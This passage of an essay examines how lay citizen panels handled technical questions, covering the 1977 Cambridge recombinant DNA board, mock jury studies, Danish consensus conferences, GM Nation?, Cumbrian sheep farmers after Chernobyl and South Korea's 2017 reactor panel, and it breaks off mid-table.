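City Manager James Sullivan chose the members. He told the council why he had rejected two other kinds of board (City of Cambridge, 1976). If the board combined supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, he expected the supporters and opponents to spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a board of biologists because the experts disagreed about the hazards and he doubted that he could find any who had not already made up their minds.

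He appointed nine residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city's health commissioner, who was to chair it, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four men and four women to vote. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, took the chair. The others included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, the secretary of a hospital board, a former city councillor and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University.

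The board was therefore less of a lay body than its reputation suggests. None of its members had spliced a gene, but the doctor and the nurse knew how infections spread, which mattered more to the question than knowing how to splice genes. It was also not a typical mini-public, because Sullivan picked the members himself instead of holding a lottery. Park and Thacher (1977) point out in *Dealing With Experts* that choosing members this way works only when the officials in charge want an independent board. Cambridge shows what capable, public-spirited people can do without specialist knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about what a random sample of citizens could do.

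### A hundred hours and a unanimous report

Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It was to review the NIH guidelines, the methods for containment and for checking that laboratories complied, and the procedures for accidents such as fires. It could hire scientific consultants with his approval, and it could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

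According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The combined 100 hours is about three times Chwalisz's four-day minimum. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The board also held a mock trial in which scientists for and against the research questioned one another while the members listened.

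Scheffler describes the board as a citizens' court that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". People who cannot settle a scientific dispute themselves can use a standard of proof to decide what to do if the experts still disagree. Under this standard, any remaining reasonable doubt was a reason to add a safeguard or refuse permission.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH required. Its main additions were these:

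- Every P3 experiment would have to use bacteria that met at least the "EK-2" standard, meaning a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory.
- The universities would strengthen their own safety committees.
- Somebody would have to monitor whether modified organisms escaped, and study the health of the local population.
- A new city committee would oversee all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge.

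It also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry, keep a registry of people who worked in these laboratories and pay for monitoring their health.

About a month later, the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the board's eight proposals, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The new law created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee and banned any experiment too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with EK-2 bacteria. The National Library of Medicine notes that it also put representatives of laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees and required safety training for workers. Cambridge also turned the NIH guidelines into law. On their own, the guidelines carried no legal penalty, although a scientist who broke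 them could lose a grant, and they did not apply to privately funded work.

### How good the judgement was

Scientists from Harvard and the NIH had assured the board's members that the existing guidelines were more than adequate, and the mayor wanted a ban. The members rejected both positions, which is fairly good evidence that nobody steered them. However, Park and Thacher suggest that any representative committee under so much public attention would have stayed near the middle, so the members may simply have split the difference.

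The board members' reasons count against the cynical reading. In a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky writes that the board noticed how many assurances of safety relied on analogy and evolutionary theory instead of data. Berger, an environmental lawyer for New York State who had worked on that state's inquiry, reached a similar conclusion. He called the guidelines educated guesswork because they assumed, without experimental evidence, that DNA from organisms closer to humans was more dangerous. Krimsky adds that the guidelines concentrated on short-term risks, whereas the board worried about diseases that might take years to appear. The board therefore wanted a registry of laboratory workers, which would let researchers trace such diseases later. Members could see this gap in the guidelines without knowing how an enzyme cuts DNA, though they did need to know how epidemiologists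 connect an illness to its cause.

Scientists on both sides praised the result. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, as saying that the board had educated itself very well and had shown "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was about using EK-2 bacteria in P3 laboratories, a combination he thought safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the combination added a layer of caution with little trouble for the researcher.

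Praise from the losing side is stronger evidence than praise from the winners, but neither man had tested what the members knew. Much of the other favourable testimony comes from people with a stake in the board's success, including Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, argues that historians, journalists and activists made Cambridge into a role model for public participation, and that the events were less revolutionary.

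The extra safeguards may also have been unnecessary. By June 1977 most of the molecular biologists at one major conference were saying publicly that the early warnings, including their own, had been exaggerated. The board could not have known this in January, and excess caution did little harm. Harvard lost almost no time, because its P3 laboratory was not due to be ready until May or June. MIT had some P3 laboratories ready and had to wait another month while the council considered the report.

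The rules did not drive the research away either. According to Scheffler, ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own regulations on recombinant DNA by 2024, and the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that companies came to prefer places with local rules because the rules made public opposition more predictable. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, so the cluster is weaker evidence that regulation helped than that it did little harm.

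### What took the place of technical knowledge

Public disagreement among scientists did much to make up for the board members' limited technical knowledge. Each side had a reason to look for weak points in the other's claims, and the members could watch how well each claim held up. Park and Thacher, who belonged to Science for the People, think the availability of opposing experts was a major reason the board was so critical of official assurances. This requires experts who are willing to dissent, as Harvard professors did when they opposed their own university's laboratory in front of the city council. A panel may hear no such dissent if everyone who understands a technology works for the companies that build it, which is one argument for outside evaluators of AI.

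The board's control over its own inquiry mattered too. Harvard had reportedly arranged the speakers at the council hearings, but the board could seek information from anyone, and it heard from technicians who knew how people actually behaved in laboratories. Vellucci had already established that scientists should speak in terms laypeople could follow. Over several months, members could ask again about points they had missed, and Park and Thacher report that all were encouraged to help define the unresolved issues.

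The question was also narrow enough to answer. Hayes said the board took its additional safeguards from the reports of other groups that had studied the research. The EK-2 rule, for example, came from a University of Michigan study that had proposed it for all four levels of containment. Michigan's regents had limited it to P3 and P4 to save money. So the board had to recognise a sensible biological safety standard and decide whether the extra protection was worth the trouble, which takes much less expertise than inventing one. However, the members could only choose among safeguards that experts had already thought of.

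Cambridge had only one board, so there is no way to tell which of these features mattered most. A board with less time or without an infectious disease specialist might have done just as well, or much worse.

### The questions the board left aside

The board acknowledged in its report that the controversy raised philosophical issues "beyond the scope of our charge", including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing. Park and Thacher regretted this. They wanted an inquiry into who would profit from genetic engineering, how people would use it and which alternatives society was ignoring. But they accepted that it would have been bizarre for the board to take this on by itself when no large political movement was asking for it.

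They describe the omission accurately, but it is a weak criticism of the board. The city could intervene because Massachusetts law gave local authorities broad powers over threats to public health. The council could write a rule about bacteria into law within weeks, but it would probably have had no power to act on a finding that genetic engineering would mostly benefit drug companies.

A board that answers a narrow question can still miss a danger that nobody thought to ask about. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The board's instructions didn't rule that subject out, since an engineered weapon would threaten public health, but they directed its attention to containment and accidents. A laboratory can follow every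 containment rule while someone in it makes something harmful on purpose. Consensus conferences try to avoid such omissions by having their panels set the questions.

### Contested science before mock juries

Nobody tested what the Cambridge board understood, so evidence of lay understanding has to come from experiments in which researchers show lay people a scientific dispute and then question them about it. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011), in *Science in the jury box*, recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty at a Delaware courthouse and divided them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a video of a robbery trial based on a real case, then deliberated.

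Police in the trial had found two hairs in the robber's discarded sweatshirt, and mitochondrial DNA from the hairs matched the defendant's. This DNA lies outside the cell nucleus and passes from mother to child, so all relatives in the same maternal line share it. A match therefore narrows down the suspects but doesn't identify one person. Most of the jurors had never heard of mitochondrial DNA.

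The prosecution's expert testified that only 1 in 5,072 white men would match the hairs. The defence expert objected that this figure ignored heteroplasmy, a condition in which one person carries more than one version of the DNA sequence. Because of heteroplasmy, the FBI did not rule a man out when his DNA differed from the sample at a single point, so the estimate should have included these near matches too. In his closing speech the prosecutor called this irrelevant because nothing showed that the defendant had the condition. He was wrong, because the issue was how many other men the test would fail to rule out.

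An earlier version of the study, *Science in the Jury Box* (2007), reports the results more fully. Jurors correctly answered an average of 5.6 of eight factual true-or-false questions after the video and 5.8 after deliberation. These scores are decent but not impressive, since guessing would get about half right. When asked to define mitochondrial DNA in their own words, 82% of jurors made at least one correct statement and 19% made at least one error.

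The jurors did better on a trap the researchers had set. The defendant mentioned a half-brother who had the same father but a different mother. Neither the experts nor the lawyers explained that the half-brother's DNA would not be expected to match the DNA from the hairs, but after deliberating, 90% of jurors got this right by applying a fact from the testimony.

Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy. About two-thirds said after deliberation that it still had to be considered, but the transcripts show some of them repeating the prosecutor's mistaken argument. Jurors were good at learning what both experts agreed on and noticeably worse at handling the point in dispute. That is a problem for the substitution argument, because a panel needs the most help where the experts disagree.

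The evidence here also gives the literacy argument some support. Jurors with more education scored higher, as did those who had taken more science and mathematics courses. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reports that deliberation helped the least educated jurors most, but the average gain from deliberation was only a fifth of a question, far too small to substitute for education.

Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, used the same experiment to test whether better tools would help. Some jurors received a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and a checklist of questions about the DNA evidence. According to *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006), they understood more after deliberation than jurors who could only take notes. Letting jurors put questions to the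 experts made no measurable difference. That result counts against crediting Cambridge's success to questioning, but the comparison is limited because the jurors asked follow-up questions after a one-hour video, while the Cambridge board spent 75 hours with live witnesses.

Real jurors seem to ask experts about the right things. Hans describes a study by Shari Diamond and colleagues of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8% concerned the expert's credentials or experience, and a third were about causation. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. If the Cambridge board worked the same way, its infectious disease specialist may have improved the whole group's deliberations.

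The evidence is less clear on whether an opposing expert helps people tell good science from bad. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave mock jurors a case summary with either strong or weak expert testimony, and some also received testimony from an opposing expert. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert even when that expert's work was sound, and did not make them any better at spotting weak work. In other experiments that Hans reviews, defence experts reduced the influence of fingerprint and firearms evidence. Those results show that a second expert can change jurors' minds, but not that the jurors judge more accurately. Together, these findings suggest that public disagreement could have made the Cambridge board cautious about every claim, including the true ones. The board's decision to add safeguards to guidelines that may already have been strict enough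 fits that pattern.

Hans notes that the fair comparison for a jury is with a judge. In one classic study, judges agreed with 78% of jury verdicts, and later research found no more disagreement in complex trials than in simple ones. Judges may misread science too, so agreement does not prove that either was right. Cambridge's lay board should likewise be compared with the councillors, who had split 5–4 after two crowded hearings.

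Contests between experts also fail when one side calls no expert to answer the other. Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and found 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies from person to person. The jury therefore assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one, and set the damages accordingly.

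## Consensus conferences and the British debate on GM crops

The lay panel in a consensus conference writes its own questions, whereas the Cambridge board answered one that the city manager had set. The Danish Board of Technology, which informed parliament and the public about new technologies, held the first of these conferences in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture.

### From invitation to report

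The Danes adapted an American format that had no lay members and put citizens at the centre of it. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) explains that panels of experts had met in the United States since 1977 to assess medical technologies. *How to involve ordinary citizens in complex political decisions* (Visscher 2012) reports that the Danish Board of Technology had always relied on experts and opinion formers until one Friday afternoon, when its staff, over a few beers, thought of inviting complete novices. Lars Klüver, who managed the 1987 conference, recalls that everyone still liked the idea after the weekend. Marris and Joly write that the Board saw gene technology as a typical case of science meeting society, and that the technology was still at an early stage.

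The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* includes the Board's 2002 description of its method. By then the Board had held 22 conferences, all variations on the same procedure. It invites about 1,000 randomly chosen adults to apply and picks 14 of those who are interested, with as wide a mix as possible of age, gender, education, occupation and region. The panel reads information material and meets for two preparatory weekends. Members get to know one another, write the questions for the conference and help select the experts.

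The conference lasts three days and is open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts give talks that answer the panel's questions, on subjects such as biology, law, finance and ethics. The next morning the panel asks individual experts to clarify or expand on their answers, and the audience can ask questions too. The experts and the audience then leave, and the panel writes its own answers. It discusses a first draft late in the evening, and smaller groups polish the text. According to Perko (2025) in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, the members reach consensus by looking for wording that everyone accepts, rather than by majority vote or negotiation.

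On the third day the panel presents its report. The experts may clear up misunderstandings and correct factual errors, but they cannot change the panel's opinions. The Board then sends the report to members of parliament with the experts' written contributions.

The third day is a useful substitute for technical understanding, because a panel that has misunderstood the science can fix the mistake before anyone acts on it, and the experts don't get a veto over the panel's values. It works less well when the experts disagree about the facts, because a correction may then be one side's opinion. It is hard to say how panels deal with this in practice. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, observed that few researchers had studied how citizens and experts interact at these conferences.

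### What the Danish parliament did

After the 1987 conference, parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices. The Board also credits its conferences with a ban on genetic testing for employment and insurance.

These specific decisions followed the panel's report but may not have resulted from it. Toft's *Denmark* (1996) describes a country already cautious about gene technology. In 1986, a year before the panel met, a heated public debate had led to a law that virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms. Parliament had also paid for a campaign to inform the public. It might have refused to fund the animal research even without the panel. Denmark relaxed the ban in 1991 in response to a European directive.

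The politicians themselves would provide better evidence. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewed some in depth. Joss concluded that public participation helps representative institutions to assess technology but does not replace their own assessment. Horst and Irwin, in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, argue against judging Danish consensus-building only by its short-term effects on policy. That is reasonable, but it makes it much harder to test whether the conferences work.

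### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

An American adaptation provides measurements of what panellists learned. In March 2008 a research centre at Arizona State University ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement (using technology to extend people's abilities). The official report, *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008), covers six panels, at sites from New Hampshire to California, and the 74 people who completed the process.

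The organisers recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements, not by lottery. Panellists were fairly representative in age, sex and race but not in education or politics: 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of the population, and 9% were Republicans, compared with 27%. They each received $500 and a 61-page briefing, which a project manager from the Danish Board had helped to review. Each panel met in person for a weekend, joined the other five for nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and met for a second weekend to write its report.

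Panellists took a six-question quiz before and after, and their average score rose from 4 to 5.3. A second measure, scored from −6 to 12, gave extra credit for confident correct answers, no credit for lucky guesses and a penalty for confident wrong answers. The average on this measure rose from 3.7 to 9. Panellists became more confident mostly about things they had right, although Drummond and Fischhoff had worried that learning might raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge.

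The quiz was narrow, however. It tested definitions of terms such as "nanoscience" and "transhumanist", which would not help anyone decide whether the government should pay for brain implants. A fuller analysis, *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), found that quiz scores did not explain people's opinions or how they changed. Cobb suggests that the facts in the quiz had no logical bearing on those opinions.

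Opinions did change. Beforehand, 55% of panellists had no view on whether the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks; afterwards, only 3% had none. The share who expected more benefit than risk doubled from 23% to 46%, while the share who expected more risk than benefit rose from 6% to 28%. Among people who had an opinion, the share of optimists fell from about 51% to 47%, and the share of pessimists rose from about 13% to 29%. Nearly everyone still felt hopeful about the technologies, but more people also felt worried.

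Cobb's results for five possible uses show that the panellists did not simply turn against the technology:

| Possible use | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
| Sending information to the brain during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
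| Sending information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |
| Drugs that prevent prisoners from escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |

Support for the medical use stayed very high, and opposition to all the other uses grew. This matches the written reports, in which five of the six panels wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancement. The consistency is some evidence that members had reasons for their views.

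People might instead have joined the majority in their group. If so, each panel's average opinion should have moved further towards the side it started on, and the spread of opinions should have shrunk. On the balance of risks and benefits, Cobb found the first pattern at only one site and the second at only one other. Social pressure therefore seems a poor explanation, at least on an unfamiliar topic where few people had a firm position to defend. But the forum had no control group, so reading the briefing alone might have caused some of the change, much as people in Minozzi and colleagues' experiment learned facts without group discussion.

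### What went wrong online

The online sessions let panellists from distant sites talk to one another and to experts, but many disliked them. In *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011) studied the transcripts and drew on interviews with the panel in Madison, Wisconsin. All 13 members whose recorded interviews survived said they had felt heard and comfortable in person. Only five clearly said the same of the online sessions, and another five said the opposite. The online sessions were held by text chat, and only some panellists could write at a time. One member joked that nobody could dominate when they were "only chat-active one-sixth of the time". Others found the discussion chaotic and had little say in how it ran.

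These interviews may make the in-person meetings look better than they were, because the people who ran the meetings also conducted the interviews. But across all six sites, the share of panellists who preferred to deliberate face to face rose from 33% before the forum to 70% afterwards, while the share who preferred to deliberate entirely online fell from 18% to 3%.

The moderators' control of the subject was a more serious problem. In two of the sessions, panellists posted more than 40 comments or questions about risks to health, safety and the environment, such as how factory workers might be exposed to tiny particles. The moderators repeatedly ruled such questions too broad or off topic because the forum was about human enhancement.

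The briefing had encouraged panellists to look further ahead, using fictional scenes of the future such as a brain chip that loads information overnight and a sewage system that identifies people by their DNA. Several Madison members complained that it barely mentioned health and environmental risks. One recalled that an expert had offered reassurance that scientists were taking care of safety. This panellist became much more cautious after reading about the risks independently, but by then only the last session remained. Questioning the expert had not helped, because the panellist didn't yet know enough to doubt the answer and nobody else had challenged it.

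### GM Nation?

Britain had copied the Danish format in 1994. Times Higher Education reported that 16 lay people spent two weekends preparing seven questions about plant biotechnology, then debated them with experts for three days in front of an audience. In 2003 Britain held a much larger public exercise.

An official advisory body on biotechnology initiated GM Nation?, a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government sponsored the debate and pledged to consider lay views alongside expert advice. One stated aim, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to learn what the public thought, "particularly at the grass roots level".

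Most of the debate was open to anyone. Open University teaching material cites estimates of 400 to 700 meetings around the country. Organisers supplied booklets to start the discussion and a video, which most people found uninspiring and ignored. Participants could fill in a feedback form on paper or online. The campaign site GMWatch summarises the 36,557 replies in *Most Britons oppose GM crops*: 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances.

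Campaigners and other people with strong views had the most reason to attend a meeting and send in a form. The organisers anticipated this and recruited ten "narrow but deep" discussion groups to find out whether a silent majority thought differently. They excluded anyone with much previous knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, near the beginning and end of the debate, with time in between to look into the subject.

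At their first meetings these recruits were less hostile than the people who returned forms, and more of them were unsure. According to the debate's final report, they then became more willing to accept some benefits, especially for medicine and for developing countries, but also more worried about the risks. The more they found out, the more convinced they were that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health.

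Independent researchers evaluated the debate with official backing. They considered it an important experiment that fell short of its potential and overstated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). In *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the returned forms with equivalent answers from a representative sample. Public opinion was more divided than the forms suggested, with a good deal of ambivalence alongside outright opposition. Collecting 37,000 forms did not fix this, because if keen opponents are several times as likely as other people to reply, they will be over-represented however many forms come in.

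The other weakness was that organisers of open meetings can hand out a booklet but cannot ensure that anyone reads it. In *GM Foods*, Marchant and Askland (2003) argue that public participation usually involves either a few people, often from interest groups, or many people with no way to ensure they are informed. They cite GM Nation? as an example. They hoped that online deliberation would help, but the American forum's experience five years later suggests that this is more difficult than it might seem.

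The recruited groups show that recruitment and learning time have different effects. Recruiting people who had not made up their minds corrected the impression that almost everyone opposed GM crops. Learning time then made those people's views firmer and, on the risks, more negative. Becoming better informed did not lead them to welcome the crops, which is consistent with the weak link between knowledge and approval in surveys.

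However, members of these groups mostly informed themselves, from whatever sources they came across during a heated national argument. A Danish citizens' jury in 2005 heard experts and officials before deliberating about new GM plants. According to Participedia, most of its 16 members thought growing them in Denmark under strict control would be beneficial. They might have been more favourable because they heard experts, because they lived in a different country, or because some of the plants were for industrial use and not for food. Two such small exercises are not enough to show how much each of these mattered.

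### What the sheep farmers knew

In the processes described so far, experts teach lay people. Scholars in science studies, which examines how scientists work and how the public deals with them, object that lay people may also know things the experts need. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, describes their best-known example, drawing on interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England.

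In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on upland Britain. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas. The restrictions across the UK covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Scientists were confident that contamination would fall below the legal limit within three weeks. When it didn't, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Many farmers lost money because they had followed advice to hold on to their lambs.

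The scientists had based their prediction on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. On such soil, lambs would eat contaminated grass once and the problem would fade. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Grass took it up through the roots, lambs ate the grass, and contamination stayed high for years.

Other mistakes came from ignorance of sheep farming. Scientists tried to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination by spreading different amounts on separate plots of hillside and fencing sheep into each one. Farmers warned that the sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass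 in the valleys. Farmers knew that there was very little valley grass and that overgrazing it would harm the next year's lambs.

The scientists needed the farmers' knowledge to do their work, even though the farmers knew little about the chemistry of caesium and were not technically literate in the usual sense. A process that only briefs citizens, without asking what they know, would miss this kind of knowledge.

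The farmers also had to decide whether to believe government scientists, who insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Many farmers suspected that some of it came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire had spread contamination in 1957. The scientists relied on the ratio of two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about twice as much of the long-lived form as of the short-lived one, whereas older material from Sellafield contained about ten times as much. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

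So the farmers were partly right. They based their view mostly on how the authorities had behaved: the secrecy after the fire, the failed three-week prediction and the refusal to admit mistakes. Wynne lists these among the criteria lay people use to judge experts, along with who employs the experts and whether they listen to criticism. The farmers could use such criteria to see that the official certainty was unjustified, but not to work out how much of the caesium came from each source, and one farmer thought steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had caused the hot spots.

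The farmers judged experts much better than the less science-literate readers did in the study of disputed scientific claims, probably because the farmers had watched these institutions for 30 years.

Wynne's case is weaker as an argument for lay panels in general. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of the book that contains the study, called its findings hardly surprising: local people struggled to understand the science, rarely knew where to find reliable information and distrusted experts. The farmers also missed the most damaging error, which was about the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne that the government had ignored their warnings, so listening to a wider range of scientists might have prevented it.

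Hill farmers are specialists in hill farming, and a panel of 14 people chosen at random would almost certainly not include one. Organizers can bring their knowledge into a consensus conference by calling them as witnesses, as the Cambridge board did with laboratory technicians, or by consulting them separately, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council.

### Who sets the agenda

The farmers and the scientists also disagreed about which question to answer. The scientists wanted to know how long fallout from Chernobyl would last. The farmers wanted to know whether the hills had been contaminated before 1986, and asked the ministry for earlier measurements. The ministry sent them data for the coast but none for the hilltops. Critics worry that organisers of lay panels similarly limit the discussion to what experts can readily answer. The panel can then deliberate well about a question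 that leaves out its main concern.

The American forum supports this criticism. The moderators partly kept environmental damage off the agenda. Three of the six final reports still raised it, but members had lost the chance to put many of their questions about it to an expert, so they had less to say than they might have.

Organisers can reply that someone must set limits, because a panel free to discuss everything may produce advice too general to use. The forum supports this argument too. All six panels wanted effective regulation and better public information, and five wanted fair access, careful safety monitoring, and public and private investment to maximise the benefits. Most politicians would accept these recommendations but could not turn them into a law. Some panels were more specific and proposed a new regulatory agency or a stronger Food and Drug Administration, but none of the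 recommendations that the official report summarises is as precise as the Cambridge board's rule about weakened bacteria.

Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009) judge the forum more favourably, seeing it as proof that lay citizens can produce policy-relevant recommendations in a highly technical field. The open agenda may not be the main reason for the vagueness, since most of the technologies did not exist yet and no official was waiting for the answer. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* notes that the results had no formal link to any policymaker's decision, although researchers briefed a congressional group on nanotechnology in 2009. After the forum, panellists felt more competent to discuss politics but slightly less able to influence it.

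The moderators also narrowed the discussion in an unhelpful direction. One panellist pointed out that more than 400 products using nanotechnology were already on sale in the United States. Regulators could have acted on advice about those products much sooner than on advice about brain chips.

As a compromise, the Danish Board chooses the topic and lets the citizens' panel choose the questions within it. Andersen and Jæger (1999) write in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* that the panel sets the agenda, which is true within those limits. The Board looks for topics that are socially relevant, need expert input, raise unresolved questions of attitude and are "possible to delimit". Food irradiation meets all four conditions, but the future of human enhancement probably fails the last. The Danish jury of 2005 also had a well-defined subject, and it set concrete conditions for growing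 GM plants: careful study of the effects on groundwater, no more pollution from industrial GM plants than from conventional production, and labels on GM products. A ministry could have acted on each of these conditions, though it is unclear whether any did.

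## South Korea, 2017: citizens decide on two nuclear reactors

In June 2017 President Moon Jae-in of South Korea promised to follow a citizens' panel's decision on whether to finish Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors under construction near Busan, on the south-east coast. This went further than the earlier cases, since the Danish parliament never promised to follow a consensus conference and no official was waiting for the American forum's reports.

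### A president's promise

Moon had taken office in May after pledging to cancel the reactors and phase out nuclear power. By then builders had completed 28.8% of the work, at a cost of $1.4 billion according to Participedia, and local people expected jobs and payments from the project. Faced with objections to cancellation on these grounds, Moon handed the decision to citizens, and construction stopped for three months. The operator expected the pause to cost another 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

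The most detailed evaluation of what followed is in *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019), a Hanyang University study of such exercises in Korea. It draws on the findings of an official verification committee that observed the process. A separate nine-member committee ran the process. Research and professional bodies nominated candidates, each side in the dispute struck out names it objected to, and the government picked the members from those who remained. The reactors' supporters complained that this left no nuclear experts on the committee.

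Legally the panel could only advise, and the government eventually said so, but Moon and senior officials repeatedly said they would follow the result. The organisers thought this promise helped keep people involved. Of the 500 citizens they selected, 478 came to the orientation and 471 stayed to the end. The organisers also paid participants well, which may explain some of the high attendance.

In a December 2017 essay on The Dissolve, a supporter of the phase-out objected that Moon was avoiding a decision voters had elected him to make. The objection is fair as a point about accountability, since voters can punish a president but not 471 private citizens. But people choose a president for many reasons, and opinion on the reactors was split, so Moon's victory didn't show that most Koreans wanted to cancel them.

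### Choosing the panel

In August and September, interviewers surveyed 20,006 adults by telephone, sampled to match the population by region, gender and age. They called people up to 14 times and paid 5,000 won for an interview, which helped them reach a response rate of 50%, more than three times the usual rate for Korean telephone surveys. They asked whether construction should resume, and 5,047 people confirmed they were willing to join the panel. The organisers sorted these volunteers into 30 groups by gender, age and opinion on the reactors, then drew 500 in proportion.

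Balancing the panel by opinion prevented the over-representation of keen opponents that had spoiled the GM Nation? feedback forms. But there were no quotas for income, party support or political leaning, and the verification committee found that volunteers differed from other people in all three.

The reactors' supporters also wanted to add about 150 people who lived within five kilometres of the site. The organisers refused because the panel was supposed to represent the whole country.

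### A briefing written by opponents

Each panellist received a 70-page sourcebook. The organisers wrote chapters on the process and on nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. The two sides' chapters appeared in reverse order in half the copies, so that neither side always came first. Independent experts checked figures and citations but not arguments, because the campaign against the reactors would not agree to a wider check.

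The two sides argued over the contents for so long that the book missed the orientation on 16 September and came out on the 28th. Panellists had about two weeks to study it instead of the normal four. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors finished, complained that only 2 of its 19 objections to the opposing chapter had been accepted and 5 more mentioned in notes. It said the other 12 statements were false but presented as fact. The society was a party to the dispute, so its count isn't neutral. Still, its complaint shows that when opposing sides write a briefing, they can leave factual disputes to the panellists, who are the least equipped to settle them.

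Panellists could also watch 11 online lectures, one about the process and five from each side, and the completion rate was 92%. They posted 116 questions on a website, but some answers came late and others never came.

James Fishkin, the Stanford professor who devised deliberative polling, had set out his standards beforehand in *Why deliberative polling?*, published in the Korea JoongAng Daily. He wanted an advisory group to check the briefing for balance and accuracy, and experts to answer questions without giving speeches. He also thought a control group was desirable. The Korean organisers checked only part of the briefing, let the experts give speeches and had no control group.

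### The final three days

From 13 to 15 October the panel met at a training centre in Cheonan, south of Seoul. Its four sessions covered the general arguments, safety and the environment, electricity supply and the economy, and closing arguments. In the main sessions both sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten discussed them for about an hour, and experts then answered the groups' questions. Each expert had two minutes to answer, two to rebut the other side and one to reply to a rebuttal.

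The experts disagreed about basic facts, such as cancer rates near nuclear plants and whether the country would have enough electricity without new reactors. According to the campaigners, panellists in the third session asked everyone to stop and establish who was right. The mock jurors in the DNA experiment had the same difficulty with the disputed point.

The group discussions were weak too. Members had to speak in turn and could not respond directly to one another, and they spent much of the hour agreeing on questions for the experts. The verification committee found that a few people did most of the talking, moderators spoke too much, and members rarely consulted the sourcebook when they disagreed.

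It also found that opinion in most groups moved towards the views of women, people without degrees and people on lower incomes. This is some evidence against the fear that educated members dominate such discussions, but the committee worried that the shift could also mean groups were moving away from their best-informed members. Panellists were happier with the process, and 90.4% called it fair.

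### How opinion moved

The table shows the panel's opinion on the reactors in the three surveys for which the organisers published a trend. The other survey, at the orientation, covered topics such as how much people trusted different sources.

| When | Resume construction | Halt construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey, August–September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
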